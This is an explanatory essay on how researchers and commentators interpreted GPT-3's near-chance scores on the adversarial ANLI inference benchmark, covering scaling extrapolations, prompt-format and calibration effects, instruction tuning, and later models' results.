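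Two papers by researchers who had helped create ANLI cite GPT-3's score directly. In one, from October 2020, Williams and colleagues wrote that ANLI had proved extremely difficult for the huge GPT-3, "suggesting that it may require radically new ideas". This is the closest anyone in this group came to saying that the ANLI result counts against scaling, but they hedged the claim with "may" and did not argue for it further. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and related models, not GPT-3. These models had the most trouble with items that depend on working out who or what an expression refers to, followed by items that need outside knowledge or involve linguistic tricks.

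Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made a narrower claim in *Dynabench*. They wrote that GPT-3 "barely shows 'signs of life'" on ANLI, and took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance "on that task". The GPT-3 paper had used "signs of life" as good news about R3, and adding "barely" makes the phrase less favourable. Kiela and colleagues did believe that standard benchmarks overstate what models can do. Their solution was Dynabench, a web platform where people keep writing new items to fool the current best models and researchers train stronger models on the results. They asked for better tests and data, and did not say whether larger models would help.

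The third step holds for R2 but needs qualifying for R3, where GPT-3 did rise clearly above chance.

The sceptical argument is weakest in its conclusion that GPT-3's low scores show it relied on cues. GPT-3's good scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande suggest that some of the gains from scale survived the filtering of cues. GPT-3 also failed on WiC, although nobody had removed cues from that benchmark to defeat a model, so the result supports a broader doubt about what scale had achieved but not the specific claim about cues.

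To test that explanation fairly, one would give the same model the same kind of prompt on ANLI and on an older dataset such as MultiNLI, where the cues are known. A high score on MultiNLI and a low one on ANLI would suggest that the model relies on cues, while low scores on both would suggest that it has trouble with the task itself. Brown and colleagues did not report GPT-3's scores on SNLI or MultiNLI.

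One prominent sceptical argument, from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is that a system trained only on form, which for a language model means text, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". If they are right, GPT-3's weak ANLI score is to be expected, but even a score of 90% would not show understanding. So neither the ANLI result nor a later improvement would be strong evidence for or against their argument.

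### The Marcus and Davis probes

The best-known public critics of GPT-3, the cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus and the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, did not cite ANLI either. They wrote their own test items. Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in *MIT Technology Review* that August, "Adding a hundred times more input data has helped, but only a bit." The number of parameters had grown about a hundredfold since GPT-2, but the amount of text had grown much less. They concluded that the system learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", a far stronger claim than anything in the two papers from ANLI's creators.

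OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. Each item was the beginning of a short story or description, which GPT-3 had to continue. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests. These cover only about 80 distinct items, because Summers-Stay ran nearly every item twice, once with GPT-3 set to produce the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis judged each continuation themselves and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

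In the most famous item, someone with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained suit trousers and a stylish bathing suit decide to wear the bathing suit to court. GPT-3's most probable continuation and one sampled with some randomness often led to different verdicts. One item describes an eight-year-old whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. The most probable continuation correctly has the child born in Barcelona, while the sampled one has the child born in Tokyo.

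Marcus and Davis say openly that their selection of items was very one-sided, and they call their own totals "essentially meaningless". They designed the items to be difficult for current systems and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped every item that got a reasonable answer and kept no record of those items.

nostalgebraist agreed about the totals and objected that the selection made the individual results misleading as well. There might have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. Had the game and GPT-3 behaved identically, every surviving item would have been a failure, so the 71 successes mostly reflect some poorly understood difference between the two systems. He also thought many of the verdicts were unreasonable. In one item a diner tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 has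 the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. Nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and he thought a strange story deserved a strange continuation.

His objection is convincing about the tally. It also weakens the grape juice example. A narrator who mentions that a cold prevents someone from smelling a drink leads the reader to expect harm, and a system that continues stories could reasonably supply it. ANLI's procedure was much more careful than this one, and the models it targeted were not versions of GPT-3.

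Marcus and Davis have a better argument that does not rely on the tally. They found that GPT-3 could answer the grape juice question correctly when told that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and given "dangerous" and "safe" as options. Defenders would say this proves that GPT-3 had the knowledge, but Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. Robust inference is supposed to survive changes of wording, so a model that gets the answer only under some wordings is not inferring robustly, even if it has the relevant knowledge. However, their example is not a clean demonstration, because the task changed along with the wording, from writing the next line of a story to judging safety.

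The blogger Scott Alexander gave an improved version of GPT-3 six prompts that the model had failed in 2020. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was arguable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. They reran the items from 2020, giving 80 to the new version, text-davinci-002, using a single setting.

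| Date | Tests | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

Davis and Marcus called this "only a slight improvement" on a strict scale, though they granted that the new version gave fewer ridiculous answers and stayed on topic. Some answers improved and others got worse. GPT-3's solution for a sack of rain-soaked flour was to dry it out in 2020 and to buy more in 2022. But when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it correctly counted seven frogs in 2020 and wrongly counted five in 2022.

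They graded strictly, failing one answer about the soup that they considered fine except for its suggestion of asking for a fork. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about seven percentage points, so a five-point rise is compatible with either no improvement or a substantial one. Their objection to Alexander's six prompts also applies to their own set, because they had kept only items that a GPT-3-based game had failed. The rerun is also weak evidence about scale, since it compared an earlier GPT-3 with an updated one that was not known to be larger.

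## The view that improvement had only begun

nostalgebraist read the few-shot curve for ANLI as flat and expected the gap to fine-tuned models to remain. The same eight scores also fit a more hopeful reading. Many skills may improve along an S-curve: scores stay near chance while models are too small, climb over some range of sizes, and level off near the maximum. If so, the seven smaller models were at the flat bottom of the curve, and GPT-3's 40.2% on R3 was the start of the climb.

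### Flat stretches that ended

dxu made this argument in the comments under nostalgebraist's post. A flat curve might mean that the network's design is unsuited to the task, so that extra parameters will hardly help. It might also mean that 175 billion parameters are still too few, and that scores will shoot up at some larger size. dxu objected that nostalgebraist had assumed the design was at fault without giving any reason to prefer that explanation.

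As evidence, dxu listed eight tasks on which scores had stayed flat or noisy and then risen, including R3, RTE, CB, arithmetic and a puzzle in which the model has to remove stray punctuation from inside a word.

Arithmetic is the most striking case. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 problems of each of ten kinds and counted only exact answers as correct. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time, and every other kind less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 solved 80% of the three-digit additions and 94% of the three-digit subtractions. Memorising can't explain much of this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of the subtractions.

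These results show that a flat stretch is not proof of a ceiling, but not that any particular flat stretch will end. The flat part of a curve doesn't show whether performance is about to improve. GPT-3 could restore fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, and none of the smaller models could do it either. Accuracy on WiC also stayed near chance at every model size.

Progress on arithmetic may also be a poor guide to progress on ANLI. Exact scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right only 6% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 66%. This effect does not arise on ANLI, where each answer is a single choice among three labels.

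The sudden improvement in arithmetic may also come from how numbers are split into tokens. One GPT-3 token can contain several digits, so the model has to learn which digits each token stands for before it can add them. A commenter on a later forecasting post gave this explanation for the sudden gains on both arithmetic and word puzzles, and predicted that models that process one character at a time would improve more smoothly. If so, the gains in arithmetic came from overcoming an obstacle that hardly matters for ordinary sentences.

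### Branwen's case for going larger

Gwern Branwen had expected the benefits of size to start fading by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its prediction loss was still falling on roughly the old trend. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be worth building, and estimated by eye that WinoGrande would be solved once models reached 10 trillion parameters. Branwen also argued that standard benchmarks missed most of what was new in GPT-3, and that bad prompts had lowered its scores.

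Branwen suggested that an ability might appear late because a network first learns shortcuts, which are quicker to learn. Memorising some sums, for instance, takes less of the network's capacity than learning how to add. But memorising every sum in a huge collection of web text would take far more capacity than a general method. With enough data and training, the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict the text, and the network may switch to it fairly abruptly, which Branwen called a phase transition.

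The same explanation could apply to inference. The sceptics thought that models answered NLI items from cues in the wording. Branwen's account also predicts this for small models, but adds that real inference should replace reliance on cues once the model and its training data are large enough. GPT-3's ANLI scores would then mean only that it had not yet reached that scale. The weakness is that the explanation doesn't specify the size at which the switch should happen. Branwen recognised this problem, asking in the essay, "How do we predict what emerges when?"

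In the LessWrong comments, Branwen accused nostalgebraist of complaining about a few favourite benchmarks while ignoring the paper's main result, which was that the scaling curves continued and the model could learn tasks from its prompt. When nostalgebraist asked what Branwen took the main significance to be, Branwen called the question feigned ignorance. nostalgebraist said he had meant it sincerely and ended the exchange before they had discussed ANLI.

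In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that the GPT-3 paper had met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", and that the title of nostalgebraist's post had summed up the consensus. Branwen added that within half a year, GPT-3's writing had impressed many people, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had seen it coming. By 2022 people were dismissing the gains from scale as obvious.

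This is the recollection of someone who felt vindicated, and the consensus was probably less uniform. When dxu wrote, the most upvoted comment under nostalgebraist's post came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the results as confirming that existing trends continue. The change of mood Branwen describes also came in large part from reading what GPT-3 wrote, which is weak evidence of how well it can label ANLI items.

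### Different readings of the same graphs

The LessWrong post *Predictions for GPT-N* (2020) tried to sort the tasks more systematically. Its author went through 63 benchmarks and sub-tests, formally comparing a straight trend with a curved one for a few and judging the rest by eye. About half, including WiC, seemed unlikely to gain much from larger models. ANLI and RTE fitted neither a straight line nor a curve that levels off, and the post describes both as "stepped, unclear".

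| Task | nostalgebraist | dxu | *Predictions for GPT-N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Mostly flat | R3 noisy up to 13 billion parameters, then a jump | Stepped, unclear |
| WiC | Mostly flat | Not among the jumps | Levelling off |
| CB | Too noisy to tell | Noisy up to 13 billion, then a jump | Levelling off |
| Arithmetic | More encouraging | Flat up to 6.7 billion, then a rapid rise | Exponential growth |
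| WinoGrande | More encouraging | Not among the jumps | Unclear |

Three people drew three different conclusions from the same eight data points on CB. Their views were closer on WiC, where two expected little improvement and the third did not claim to see any.

A commenter on *Predictions for GPT-N* suggested, much as dxu had, that performance on the tasks that were levelling off might later rise sharply, as it had on arithmetic. The post's author agreed that a sudden jump is always possible but denied that arithmetic was an example. The author said the improvement in arithmetic looked sudden on the published graph but was more gradual in the underlying numbers.

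### Finnveden's method

The most careful attempt to extend the curves was Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). It proceeds in four steps.

Finnveden took the few-shot scores of all eight models and grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, with ANLI as a category of its own. To make the scores comparable, he rescaled each one so that chance became 0 and the maximum became 1. The maximum was partly guesswork. Where researchers had measured human performance, he set the maximum about 5% above it. If the maximum for ANLI is 100%, GPT-3's average rescaled score over the three rounds is about 0.06.

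He then plotted the normalised scores against each model's prediction loss instead of its number of parameters. All eight models had learned from the same amount of text, which was far more than he thought efficient for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend drawn against parameters would understate how much a larger, efficiently trained model should gain. Using loss avoids this problem if models with equal loss do about equally well on the tasks, however they reached that loss. He put loss on a logarithmic scale because its logarithm is roughly linear in the logarithms of model size, data and computation.

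**Fitting curves.** He fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, which are the usual mathematical form of an S-curve:

normalised score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *x* is the position on the horizontal axis, *m* is the value of *x* at which the score is halfway to its maximum, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises. Finnveden preferred sigmoids as a middle guess. He thought straight lines would be too optimistic above 90%, and that sigmoids were somewhat more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

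Finally, he used the scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much data and computation a model would need to reach each lower level of loss, and read the model's expected scores off the fitted curves.

Scores in most categories rose at similar rates, and their trends looked fairly straight. The outliers were arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI. He fitted sigmoids instead of straight lines to arithmetic and scrambling, and fitted neither to ANLI, where he judged that GPT-3 "just barely manages to start on an s-curve". The low ANLI scores surprised him, and he attributed them to how people had written the test.

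Finnveden was more cautious than dxu about what the sudden rises meant. He suspected that arithmetic and scrambling are narrow tasks with a trick to them, and that a model improves quickly once it finds the trick. ANLI involves a mixture of outside knowledge, plausibility and word meaning, and has no obvious trick.

Finnveden also found that Brown and colleagues' average over all benchmarks bends upwards at the largest model size partly because ten of the benchmarks are arithmetic tests. When he gave each category equal weight, most of the bend disappeared. He concluded that GPT-3 performed about as well as one would expect from the smaller models, and that near-maximum scores across the benchmarks would require at least a thousand times as much computation.

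### What one point can fix

Finnveden was right to leave ANLI out, because a score at chance reveals little about a sigmoid's steepness or midpoint. He warned that with noisy data, the middle of an S-curve is hard to locate without many points beyond it. For ANLI he had no points beyond the middle, and only one clearly above the bottom of the curve.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that R3 accuracy follows a sigmoid from 33.3% to 100% as the logarithm of the parameter count increases, passing exactly through GPT-3's 40.2%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 34.5%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The table shows how the curve changes if that model's true accuracy was a point higher or lower.

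| True R3 accuracy at 13 billion parameters | Expected accuracy at 540 billion | Parameters needed to get halfway from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 33.5% | 58% | 0.8 trillion |
| 34.5% (as measured) | 47% | 3.6 trillion |
| 35.5% | 44% | 17 trillion |

A one-point change in the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy, which is less than the standard error, changes the required size by a factor of four to five in either direction. The calculation also assumes that accuracy follows a sigmoid that levels off at 100%. A curve that leveled off at 45% would fit the 2020 scores just as well.

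Supporters of the S-curve reading made no forecast for ANLI that anyone could have checked, because they named no score, model size or date. If the next large model had scored 34%, they could have replied that the climb starts later, which dxu's argument about flat stretches allows. dxu criticised nostalgebraist for judging results in hindsight without making concrete predictions, but dxu's own argument has the same fault on ANLI. nostalgebraist had at least said that the gap to fine-tuned models was unlikely to close, so a larger model that closed it would have counted against him.

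The order in which the rounds improved also fits poorly with a simple version of the view. If scores rise first on easier items, R1 should have improved first, since it was by far the easiest round for fine-tuned models. But GPT-3's clearest gain came on R3. The rounds differ in other ways, however. For example, the share of items in which numbers matter is twice as large in R1 as in R3, so the difficulty ranking for fine-tuned models may not hold for a prompted model.

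*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported that the next large model scored 39.6% few-shot on R2, compared with GPT-3's 34.0%. The R2 score had finally risen, but only to about the level GPT-3 had already reached on R3, so this could have been either a slow start to improvement or a low plateau.

### Finnveden's later verdicts

In April 2022, Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added them to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), keeping the sigmoids he had fitted only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM's average over all categories was almost exactly on the trend. SuperGLUE was above it, reading and common sense were on it, and the Winograd-type tasks and question answering were below it. He called the gains on ANLI impressive, "though nothing too surprising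 given ~sigmoidal scaling".

This supports the S-curve reading less than it may seem. Finnveden had published no ANLI extrapolation in 2020, so the verdict means only that the result fitted the general idea. The table above shows that the 2020 data allowed a wide range of scores at PaLM's size.

He listed several problems with the comparison himself. Google had not reported PaLM's loss in a comparable form, so he had inferred its position on the graph from its size and training data. The scaling laws he relied on were out of date, because DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown that the same amount of computation gives better results when used to train smaller models on more data. Two years of improvements in training methods should also have lifted PaLM above the old trend, so an average that only matched the trend might be slightly disappointing. He also wrote that he had never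 had much justification for using sigmoids.

Finnveden (2023) returned to the question in the last post of the series, after Google released PaLM 2 and OpenAI released GPT-4. He redrew the horizontal axis using the Chinchilla scaling laws and used one-shot scores for PaLM 2 because Google had not reported few-shot ones. His figures for that model's size and training data came from a press leak. He found that his comments on PaLM applied about equally well to PaLM 2, though he suggested this might be because the two models were so similar.

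A commenter objected that sigmoids extrapolate badly and recommended a formula that joins several power laws, each covering part of the range. Finnveden replied that, if this is right, how quickly models rise above chance may be a poor guide to how quickly they approach the maximum, and he found this plausible. For ANLI, it would mean that even accurate measurements of the first gains would not have been enough to predict where the curve would end.

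There is better evidence that S-curves describe averages over many tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes from 11 model families on two large collections of tests, and found that overall performance rose fairly smoothly with computation, consistent with an S-curve. An average can rise smoothly even when individual tasks improve sharply at very different model sizes, or when a few never do.

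GPT-4's published results could not settle the matter for ANLI, because OpenAI had released scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks that Finnveden was following, and ANLI was not one of them. GPT-4 beat his trend on a set of school science questions, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell short of it on WinoGrande and DROP.

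## The view that few-shot prompting hid the ability

Some readers thought GPT-3's ANLI score mostly reflected how OpenAI had prompted the model. On this view, GPT-3 might already have been able to judge whether a claim follows from a text, at least some of the time, but the few-shot prompt failed to bring this out. The arguments over flat curves and S-curves instead treat the score as a measure of what the model could do.

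arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about writing fiction with the model, states the principle behind this view: a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". To show how much prompts matter, its author had GPT-3 begin a story from four slightly different prompts, five times each. The principle is sound as logic, but it excuses every possible failure, since there is always another prompt to try. It says something about ANLI only if someone finds a way of asking that works.

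### OpenAI's explanation

Brown and colleagues noticed that several of GPT-3's weak results came from tasks that involve comparing two sentences or passages. WiC and ANLI were the clearest cases, and the researchers thought the same weakness might explain the fairly low scores on RTE and CB. They had tried several phrasings for WiC, and none scored well. They proposed that the model's design was the cause.

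GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of a word can draw on the words before it but not on those after it. In an ANLI prompt, the context comes before the hypothesis, so GPT-3 represents the context in the same way whatever the hypothesis is. It can still draw on the context when it processes the hypothesis. In BERT and RoBERTa, which are bidirectional, each word's representation draws on the text on both sides, so the context and the hypothesis can each affect how the other is represented.

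Brown and colleagues suggested that reading only from left to right could hurt GPT-3 on tasks that involve looking back to compare two texts, or rereading a long passage to give a very short answer. They named ANLI, WiC and two reading tests as possible examples, and proposed training a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3, but they did not test the conjecture. Later left-to-right models did much better on ANLI, so reading in one direction may be a handicap but does not prevent large gains on that benchmark.

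### Comparing texts and continuing them

A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and only some tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, can be written as text to continue. For WinoGrande, Brown and colleagues filled in each sentence with each of the two candidates and compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave the words that followed. In one item, Johnny, who is on a keto diet, prefers fruits to vegetables because the ___ "are saccharine", and the candidates are "fruits" and "vegetables".

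The ANLI prompt looks much less like something a person would write. One R3 example in the paper opens with the label "anli 3", printed twice. It continues with a speaker's remarks about a loophole that others have just expanded, and the statement to judge is "The loophole is now gone".

The tests are sorted below by format and by construction, with GPT-3's few-shot accuracy in percent and chance level in brackets. In StoryCloze, the model must choose the right ending to a five-sentence story.

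| | Compare two texts | Continue a text |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially built | ANLI R3: 40.2 (33.3) | HellaSwag: 79.3 (25); WinoGrande: 77.7 (50) |
| Not adversarially built | WiC: 49.4 (50); RTE: 69.0 (50) | StoryCloze: 87.7 (50) |

Task format separates GPT-3's high scores from its low ones better than adversarial construction does. WiC is the most telling case because it was not especially hard for other models. A fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.6% on it.

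The evidence is weaker for ANLI because the tests differ in more than format. ANLI's writers could change their approach whenever the target model got an item right, whereas HellaSwag's filter could only choose among machine-written endings and targeted a weaker model than ANLI's later rounds did. Fine-tuning on thousands of ANLI items also gives a model ample chance to learn the answer format, yet the best fine-tuned model scored only 48.3% on R3, against about 85% for the best models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. GPT-3's 69.0% on RTE shows that it could sometimes compare two texts when prompted in much the same way.

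Measuring the effect of format requires keeping the test the same and changing only the prompt. Brown and colleagues came close to this on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% when it continued the passage with no solved examples. It scored 86.4% when given several examples laid out as fill-in-the-blank exercises, which make it clear that the answer is exactly one word, but only 72.5% with a single example in that format. The smallest model dropped from 42.7% to 22.0% even with several examples. The fill-in-the-blank format helped only a model large enough to pick up the pattern, so a poor format can distort a comparison between model sizes as well as a single score. The paper gives only one format for ANLI.

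### Brockman's prompts

Matt Brockman, a developer with early access to GPT-3, rewrote the prompts for both ANLI and WiC in 2020. On ANLI's R3 he reached 42.5%, compared with OpenAI's 40.2%. With 1,200 items, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about two points if the errors are independent, so the 2.3-point gain could easily be due to chance. If he compared several prompts on the same items and kept the best, the true gain is probably smaller.

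He had more success with WiC. When nostalgebraist listed WiC among the tasks where few-shot prompting would probably never catch up with fine-tuning, a commenter replied that Brockman had already closed half the gap by changing the prompt. Brockman's new prompt had GPT-3 write down what the word meant in each sentence before deciding whether the meanings matched. This is an early form of chain-of-thought prompting, which later raised PaLM's scores on reasoning tasks.

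By 2023 Brockman was working at OthersideAI, which makes the writing tool HyperWrite, and reran the test there. *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context* (Brockman, 2023) reports the results for the original davinci, OpenAI's name for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Given ten solved examples, the model scored 60% on the development set with examples in plain text, 57% with examples in the data format JSON, and 55% with examples that imitated computer code. It scored 47% with no examples.

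The WiC development set has 638 items, so 60% is about five standard errors above chance. OpenAI's failure to find a good phrasing therefore did not show that GPT-3 lacked the ability. But 60% is less than half the way from chance to the fine-tuned record of 76.1%, and not far above the 55.3% that OpenAI had reported on the same set. Brockman also did part of the work by splitting the problem into steps, because GPT-3 could describe word meanings but had to be shown that it could solve the task that way.

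Layout had a larger effect on text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's updated versions. It scored 39% with the plain text examples, 63% with JSON and 65% with code. Anyone who had tried only the plain text would have concluded that the model was worse than guessing.

### Biased answers and calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) investigated why accuracy depends so much on the prompt. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four solved examples of judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and tried the examples in every order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%, depending on the examples and their order. With two examples, swapping their order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Using 16 examples did not reliably reduce the variation, and larger models' accuracy could also vary widely.

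They traced this to the model's biases towards answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When the prompt held three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Such biases can hide an ability almost completely. Suppose a model gives every positive review a higher probability of being positive than it gives any negative review, but every probability is above 50%. It will answer "positive" every time and score 50% on a balanced test, even though it has distinguished them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues found a milder case, where moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

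Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by asking about an input with no content. They keep the prompt as it is, put "N/A" in place of the review, and record the probability of each answer. An unbiased model would give each answer 50%, but in one case GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divide the model's probability for each answer on a real item by its probability for the same answer on the empty one:

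adjusted score of answer *i* = *p*(*i* given the real item) / *p*(*i* given the empty item)

The method then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. If GPT-3 gave a real review a 55% probability of being positive, its adjusted scores would be 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "negative", so the answer would change to negative. The method needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs.

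They did not test ANLI, but they tested the NLI tasks CB and RTE. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five random sets of examples, or its accuracy on a single prompt when it was given no examples.

| Solved examples | CB, uncalibrated | CB, calibrated | RTE, uncalibrated | RTE, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| 1 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
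| 4 | 45.2 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| 8 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

Calibration helped a good deal on CB but hardly at all on RTE. CB is more similar to ANLI than RTE is, so some of GPT-3's ANLI errors may well have come from a bias towards one label. However, CB's development set has only 56 items, so any single score on it is imprecise.

An unlucky choice of examples cannot explain the ANLI result. Brown and colleagues drew new random examples for every test item, so the published score averages over at least a thousand prompts per round. Averaging evens out lucky and unlucky choices, but it doesn't remove a constant preference for a common word such as "True" or the errors caused by each prompt's own bias. Nobody can tell from the accuracy alone how much either of these lowered the score.

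### Instruction tuning

If GPT-3 did poorly because it did not understand the task it was given, teaching a model to follow instructions should help. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this at Google in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They used instruction tuning, or fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new ones. They started with a left-to-right model with 137 billion parameters and called the tuned version FLAN.

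They collected 62 existing datasets, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test FLAN on one type of task, they trained a separate copy without that cluster. For the NLI test, they also left out the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to NLI. They also listed the permitted answers at the end of each classification question. Otherwise a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", leaving too little on the exact word that the researchers check. GPT-3's ANLI prompt already named its three options, so this problem probably had little effect on its score.

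FLAN, given no solved examples, beat few-shot GPT-3 on ANLI by a large margin. Wei and colleagues' explanation supports the format view. They argue that ordinary text seldom contains a passage followed by a claim and a verdict on whether the claim follows, so an NLI item is awkward to present as text to continue and much more natural as a question about whether one statement implies another.

FLAN's results on other tasks fit this explanation. Instruction tuning helped most on tasks that are easy to state as instructions, such as NLI and question answering. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Most of these tests ask for the rest of a sentence or passage, which already resembles ordinary text prediction, so an instruction adds little.

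FLAN's lead over GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because FLAN's base model had trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues therefore tested the base model before tuning, using GPT-3's prompts, and found that tuning significantly improved results on most datasets. That comparison is fairer but imperfect, because OpenAI had chosen those prompts to suit GPT-3.

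### One test on successive OpenAI models

In March 2023 OthersideAI tested a series of OpenAI models on the R3 development set for *Evaluating GPT on the ANLI tasks* (2023). It used two few-shot prompts, both of which had the model write some reasoning before its verdict. The shorter prompt asked for the relevant part of the background and a brief evaluation. The longer one also asked for the point of contention and an explanation of the difference that a child could understand.

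| Model | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 34.0 | 34.1 |
| text-davinci-001 | 34.6 | 34.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 53.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 version) | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5 | 69.75 |

The original GPT-3 did worse here than in OpenAI's own test, by about three standard errors. A poor prompt can evidently erase its entire lead over chance, perhaps because these prompts held fewer examples or because the model's written reasoning led to wrong answers. But no reported prompt raised its score much above 40%. Asking for reasoning, which had helped on WiC, did not help on R3.

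Scores depended far more on the model than on the prompt. Switching prompts changed a model's score by at most eight points, while the best scores of the first and last models differed by more than 35 points. The longer prompt lowered the scores of the middle models, and only GPT-4 gained more than a tenth of a point from it.

The models also differ in what they learned before instruction tuning, so the tuning alone may not explain the rise. OpenAI had already tuned text-davinci-001 to follow instructions, and it still scored at chance. The first large gain came with text-davinci-002, which Brockman thought OpenAI had probably built on Codex, its model for writing computer code. GPT-4 was a new model. Brockman also warned that OpenAI might have accidentally trained the later models on WiC's test data. The same could be true of ANLI, which had been public since 2019.

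### The sceptic's rejoinder

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still deny that GPT-3 had a hidden ability. If a model can judge inferences only after its developers have trained it on similar tasks, the training may have created the ability rather than revealed it.

The objection has some force against FLAN. Wei and colleagues withheld NLI and paraphrase data from the version they tested on NLI, but that version was still trained on reading comprehension. That cluster includes BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Rewriting the question as a statement produces an item very similar to two-label NLI. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective.

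The first of two replies is that the tuning used at most about 250 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of what the base model had already been trained on. That seems very little data for learning inference from scratch, although RoBERTa learned the habits of ANLI's writers from a comparably small dataset.

The other reply is stronger. Wei and colleagues applied the same kind of tuning to models of five sizes and tested them on withheld tasks, including NLI. The tuning helped the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. If the tuning data had supplied the ability on its own, the smaller models should have improved too. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the tuning tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. They also tried tuning with only inputs and outputs,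 or with the dataset's name in place of instructions. The model then did substantially worse on new tasks, so practice on related tasks was not enough to produce the full gain.

These results are averages over several kinds of task, so they do not establish the point for ANLI alone, but they make it likely that the large base model contributed something its smaller versions lacked. It is less certain that the original GPT-3 had as much to contribute, because it was trained on far less text than FLAN's base model and no change of prompt had improved its ANLI results much.

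## What larger models scored on the same tests

nostalgebraist expected few-shot prompting to stay well behind fine-tuning on ANLI, while dxu thought the scores might shoot up at some larger size. Later results favoured dxu. In 2023 Google's PaLM 2 Large scored 67.1% on R3 with one solved example, where GPT-3 had scored 35.1%. How much of that rise came from size is harder to say, because the newer models also differed from GPT-3 in their training data, their design and sometimes their prompts.

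### Scores from 2022 and 2023

The table shows one-shot accuracy in percent. The figures for PaLM, PaLM 2 and Falcon come from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), which describes the Falcon models built by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 32.0 | 33.9 | 35.1 |
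| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | – | 39.7 | – |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 52.6 | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| PaLM 2 Small (2023) | not published | not published | 53.1 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| PaLM 2 Medium (2023) | not published | not published | 58.1 | 49.5 | 54.5 |
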